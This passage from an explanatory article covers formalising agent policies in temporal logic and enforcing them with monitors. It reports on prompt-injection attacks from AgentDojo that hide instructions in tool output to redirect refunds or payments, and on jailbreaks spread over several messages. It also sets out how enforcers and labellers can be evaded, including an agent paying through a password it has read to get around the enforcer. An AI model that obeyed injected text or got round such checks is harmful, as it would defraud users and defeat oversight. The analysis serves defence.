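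| A new approval for each refund (alternate precedence) | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Every approval leads to a refund: G(approve → F refund) | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

All four accept the ordinary run ⟨approve, refund⟩, so a quick trial would not distinguish them. The last one reverses the rule and allows every unapproved refund.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people make such errors. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a research talk, and neither he nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed. Over two years, the team surveyed three groups of students (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and in later rounds they also judged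 whether a trace satisfied a formula. Errors occurred in all three tasks, among researchers as well as students. Participants made the most errors when translating English into formulas, which is what people do when they write rules.

One survey question concerns sentences of the form "if this ever happens, that must always hold", such as "if the account is ever closed, refunds must always be blocked". To express this rule, the shop needs G(close → G ¬refund). The word-for-word translation, F close → G ¬refund, also forbids refunds before the closure, because its G applies from the start of the trace. The harmless run ⟨approve, refund, close⟩ therefore violates it, and an enforcer would stop the agent from closing the account of any customer who had just received a refund.

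Published formulas can have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues describe an example rule under which an agent that has read untrusted content must get a new confirmation before it sends anything. Their formula has the form (¬send) W reconfirm, which has no term for reading. It forbids an unconfirmed message even if the agent has read nothing, and it accepts ⟨reconfirm, read, send⟩, where the confirmation came too early to cover the untrusted text. The formula G(read → ((¬send) W reconfirm)) would match the description.

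Ready-made patterns reduce such errors. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, had 215 participants formalise compliance rules in LTL, in a language for processing event streams, or in specification patterns, which are named templates much like those of DECLARE. The rules written with patterns were more correct overall, although more advanced users did about equally well with the event language. However, a reader may take a template's name to mean something slightly different from its formula. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, tested this for a language used to write software requirements. People understood the common patterns well, but the team concluded that we cannot simply assume the intuitive and formal meanings agree.

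### Translation by language models

A company with a forty-page manual will probably have a language model write the formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested current models on requirements in ordinary prose, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no special training. The models often succeeded within a few attempts, but they also made some of the errors that matter most for an enforcer. For one requirement, several models reversed the if-then, as in the last row of the table above. Another requirement let only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often formalised only the speaker's rule or only the listeners' rule. Yet every model got a perfect score on a requirement that people had rated as hard, so a reviewer who checks only the rules that look difficult may miss the faulty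 ones.

A formula can also be well-formed but have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with grammar checks and retrieved examples. It reports that one version of this support raised the share of valid formulas from a 7-billion-parameter model from 10.0 to 92.8 percent, but only 38.5 percent had the intended meaning. With a similar version, a larger model produced the intended meaning 78.6 percent of the time.

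*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the translation task into steps to find where it fails. Its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has sentences about a warehouse, a rescue operation and traffic lights. A system first has to mark the phrases that stand for events, then translate the logic that joins them. It also has to match each phrase to a symbol in the machine's vocabulary. When the phrases were already marked, the best translator got the logic right in every test sentence. Matching phrases to symbols was much harder. In the warehouse, for instance, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`.

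| | Rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic correct, phrases already marked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every phrase in the sentence matched correctly (best result) | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All steps together (best system) | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The warehouse column is inconsistent if its last row counts fully correct formulas, since no model matched every phrase in more than 13 percent of the sentences. The scores in that row are almost identical to the share of formulas that classified two example traces correctly, so they probably measure this weaker kind of success. The models that matched the phrases were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would surely do better. The results still show that the logic of "no refund before approval" is easy to translate, and that it is harder to determine which of the shop's tools and records count as an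 approval.

In 2026 it still matters which model writes the rules. Anand and colleagues had several models write the rules for MENTOR, then measured the share of tasks on which an agent based on the small model Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs. On the operations tasks, the share was 64 percent with rules by Claude Opus 5 and 68 percent with rules by GPT-5.5, but only 34 percent with rules by Claude Sonnet.

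### Checking a translation

The simplest check is to translate the formula back into English and have a person compare the result with the policy. Xiao and colleagues do this for every formula a model writes. The check works well for omissions, because a missing half of a rule is also missing from the English, but less well for ambiguity. A model may well translate (¬refund) W approve as "refunds require approval", and the reviewer will agree, although the shop wanted a new approval for every refund. Translating back can also hide an error if the model turns an odd formula into the sensible rule it resembles.

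Test traces avoid this problem because they show what the formula permits, but they have to be well chosen. In the table of four readings, one run with two refunds distinguishes the first reading from the third, while a hundred ordinary runs with one approved refund each do not. A program can find such runs by searching the product of two automata for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. The reviewer can then answer a concrete question, such as whether one approval may cover two refunds, without knowing formal logic.

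One trace per rule is not enough to test a formula. On the rescue sentences of VLTL-Bench, 75.0 percent of the best system's formulas accepted a compliant trace and 79.4 percent rejected a violating one, but only 54.4 percent did both. Even two traces leave most behaviour untested. Anand and colleagues compare formulas with labelled traces in their translation loop, and accordingly treat agreement as evidence, not proof, that the rules fit the manual. A language model also writes the traces in this loop, so a misreading of the manual could affect both the formulas and the traces.

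Consistency analysis needs no example traces. A solver can test whether any run satisfies a formula and whether any run violates it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) measures both, separately from whether the formula means what its author intended. The second test catches rules with no effect, such as G(refund → F refund), which every trace satisfies because F ("eventually") includes the present instant. When contracts cannot all hold together, ContrAgent also lists the smallest conflicting sets, so an engineer knows which contracts to compare.

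None of these tests can detect a rule that is coherent but wrong. The reversed formula G(approve → F refund) is satisfiable, has an effect and is compatible with the confirmation rule. To find the error, a program would need a correct formula to compare it with, and as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out, no such reference exists for a new domain. Someone who knows what the policy is for must therefore make the final check.

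### When is "approved" true?

Suppose the formula is right. The automaton still reads only symbols, and something has to decide at each event whether *approve* is true. This step is called grounding. ContrAgent's predicates do this with exact tests. In the same way, the shop could define *approve* as an event that meets four conditions:

- The agent called the approval tool.
- The `status` field of the result equals "granted".
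- The order number is the one in the proposed refund.
- The approved amount is at least the amount of the refund.

An exact test gives the same answer every time, but the test can be wrong, for example if the developer leaves out the condition on the result or the order number. Anand and colleagues warn that in their rule language, naming a rule's subject does not by itself restrict the rule to events about that subject, so the developer must also write the comparison.

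Tests on text are especially error-prone. The same language has a function that checks whether one string contains another. If a developer used it to look for "approved" in a written reply from staff, the reply "not approved" would also pass. Comparing a fixed field with a fixed value prevents this error, which is a good reason to send approvals as structured data.

### Labels for ordinary language

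Some facts exist only as prose, as when a customer consents by writing "fine, go ahead" or a tool returns a paragraph of text. MENTOR's labeller, a separate language model, gives such text one label from a short list or no label. Anand and colleagues tested how much the choice of labeller matters by changing only the labeller. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which an agent based on Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs.

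| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 44 |

The labeller made little difference in retail, but in Sneaky Sasquatch, where the agent treats patients, a shield with a poor labeller was far worse than no shield. Without a shield, the same agent succeeded in all five runs on 33 percent of those tasks. The formulas and the solver were the same in every row. Model size was not decisive, since a model with 4 billion parameters did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini once it had been trained for the job.

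Labels matter even more when the rules are about the conversation itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, monitor chats for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving help that it should refuse. An attacker may spread the attempt over several harmless-looking messages, so the rules refer to order. One of them has roughly the form

F(harmful_goal ∧ X(continue ∧ substantive_help)).

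The rule matches if the user states a harmful goal and, in the next exchange, asks the assistant to continue and gets real help. Here the formula describes the forbidden pattern, so an automaton raises an alarm when it accepts. The system has ten such rules over 15 symbols. It can hold back each reply until the automata have checked it, which is easy because nobody has seen the reply yet.

The labels come from 52 hand-written text matchers, not from a language model. The matchers look for features such as numbered steps, requests to continue and phrases of refusal, and other programs combine the results into the 15 symbols. On three collections of conversations in English and Chinese, SpecGuard found many more of the attacks than four open guard models that judged each exchange separately. False alarms were rare in two of the collections and noticeably more common in the third. With the labels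 held fixed, the temporal rules, which cover consecutive exchanges, detected attacks that the other rules missed.

Li and colleagues prove that each automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula. They state that this guarantee applies only after labelling and does not assume that the labels are correct. Each alarm comes with the passages that triggered it, and a checker can replay the decision. A successful replay shows that the alarm follows from the labels, but it does not detect mislabelled passages.

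This gives a limit on the monitor's errors. If the formula matches the policy and the automaton is exact, the verdict on a conversation can be wrong only if at least one label in it is wrong. Suppose a conversation has n labelled events and the labeller gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 20, the limit is about 18 percent. The true figure is usually lower, since many wrong labels do not affect the verdict. But even with a labeller that is right 99 percent of the time, the monitor can be wrong more than 1 percent of the time, and the limit rises as the conversation gets longer. Errors are also unlikely to be independent when someone causes them on purpose, because an attacker who finds a wording that the matchers miss can use it every time. Li and colleagues acknowledge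 that publishing the rules could help people evade them.

Where the shop can choose, it should avoid the problem by asking for consent with a button. An exact test can detect a click, so neither the agent nor a labeller has to interpret it.

### From recorded events to real effects

Even if the formula and labels are correct, the enforcer can check only the events that pass through it. ContrAgent assumes that the surrounding software reports events faithfully, and Xiao and colleagues leave protecting that channel to others. If the shop's agent can also run programs and read a file containing a payment password, it can send a refund without making a refund call. The recorded trace then contains no refund and satisfies the approval rule.

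An agent can also do harm without making any call that a rule could block. Xiao and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how often this happens. AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads through its tools, such as an email. They took recorded runs of 22 models and checked each call as if it were about to happen. Their contract treats a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output and the user had not mentioned it. It blocks a call with outside effects if the call's target is untrusted and not on a list of legitimate targets for the task. For example, if a note on an order contained an instruction to pay a new bank account, the contract would block the refund agent's payment.

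Over all the models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0 to 5.3 percent, and the contract wrongly interfered with 0.8 percent of legitimate work. The team had not tuned the rules on the attacks. A second version, with rules extracted from the recorded attacks, reached 1.7 percent, but it was tested on those same attacks and so says little about new ones. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, the comparison with other defences looked like this:

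| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Time added per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | – |
| ContrAgent, not tuned on the attacks | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier that looks for injected text | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |

The tool filter stopped more attacks than ContrAgent and allowed the same amount of useful work, though it was much slower. The figures for the other defences come from AgentDojo's published results.

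The 5.3 percent figure may not hold in a live system. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, whereas an operator would have to compile one independently. The analysis also counts an attack as stopped once it is blocked, but a manipulated agent might then have tried another route, which a replay cannot show.

Of the attacks that got through, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to write the attacker's text in its answer. A rule about tool calls cannot stop these attacks. The equivalent in the shop is an agent that tells a customer about a nonexistent refund policy.

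The other 18 percent involved a call whose arguments were legitimate in themselves. For example, a hidden instruction could make the agent refund an order the customer wanted to keep, with the money going to the customer's own card. The account is on the list, the order is real, and only the reason for the call is wrong. The contract can also miss a value the model has reworded, because the contract compares values and does not track where rewritten information came from.

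Similar limits appeared on R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs, 301 of them unsafe. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts from the benchmark's own list of risks and used them to classify the runs. The contracts caught 87.0 percent of the unsafe runs, missing about 39, and 97.0 percent of their alarms were correct, with about 8 safe runs flagged. Their F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 91.8 percent, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89 for people. AgentAuditor, which has a language model judge each run with the help of stored examples, scored higher than the contracts. In the unsafe runs that the contracts missed, the harm came from the meaning of the text rather than from which calls the agent made or their order.

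### The exact guarantee

Let w be everything the agent really did in a run, r(w) the events that the enforcer recorded, and ℓ the labelling that turns those events into symbols. For a rule φ that it is able to uphold, a correctly built enforcer guarantees that

ℓ(r(w)) ∈ L(φ),

or in words, that the labelled record satisfies the formula. The shop wants to know something else, namely whether w complies with its policy. That follows if three further conditions hold:

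1. Every action that the policy covers passes through the enforcer, and the record of its result is accurate.
2. The labelling gives each symbol its correct truth value at every event.
3. The policy permits every run whose correctly labelled record satisfies φ.

The proof about the automaton supports none of these conditions, and each needs different evidence. To check the formula, the shop can find test cases on which rival readings disagree and ask the people who wrote the policy to decide them. To check the labels, it can compare a sample with the judgement of staff, using both ordinary conversations and ones in which customers tried to deceive the agent. To check the actions, it can give the payment credentials only to the enforcer and compare the payment provider's statement with the enforcer's record every day. A refund that appears only on the statement bypassed the enforcer, but the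 shop will discover it only after the money has left.
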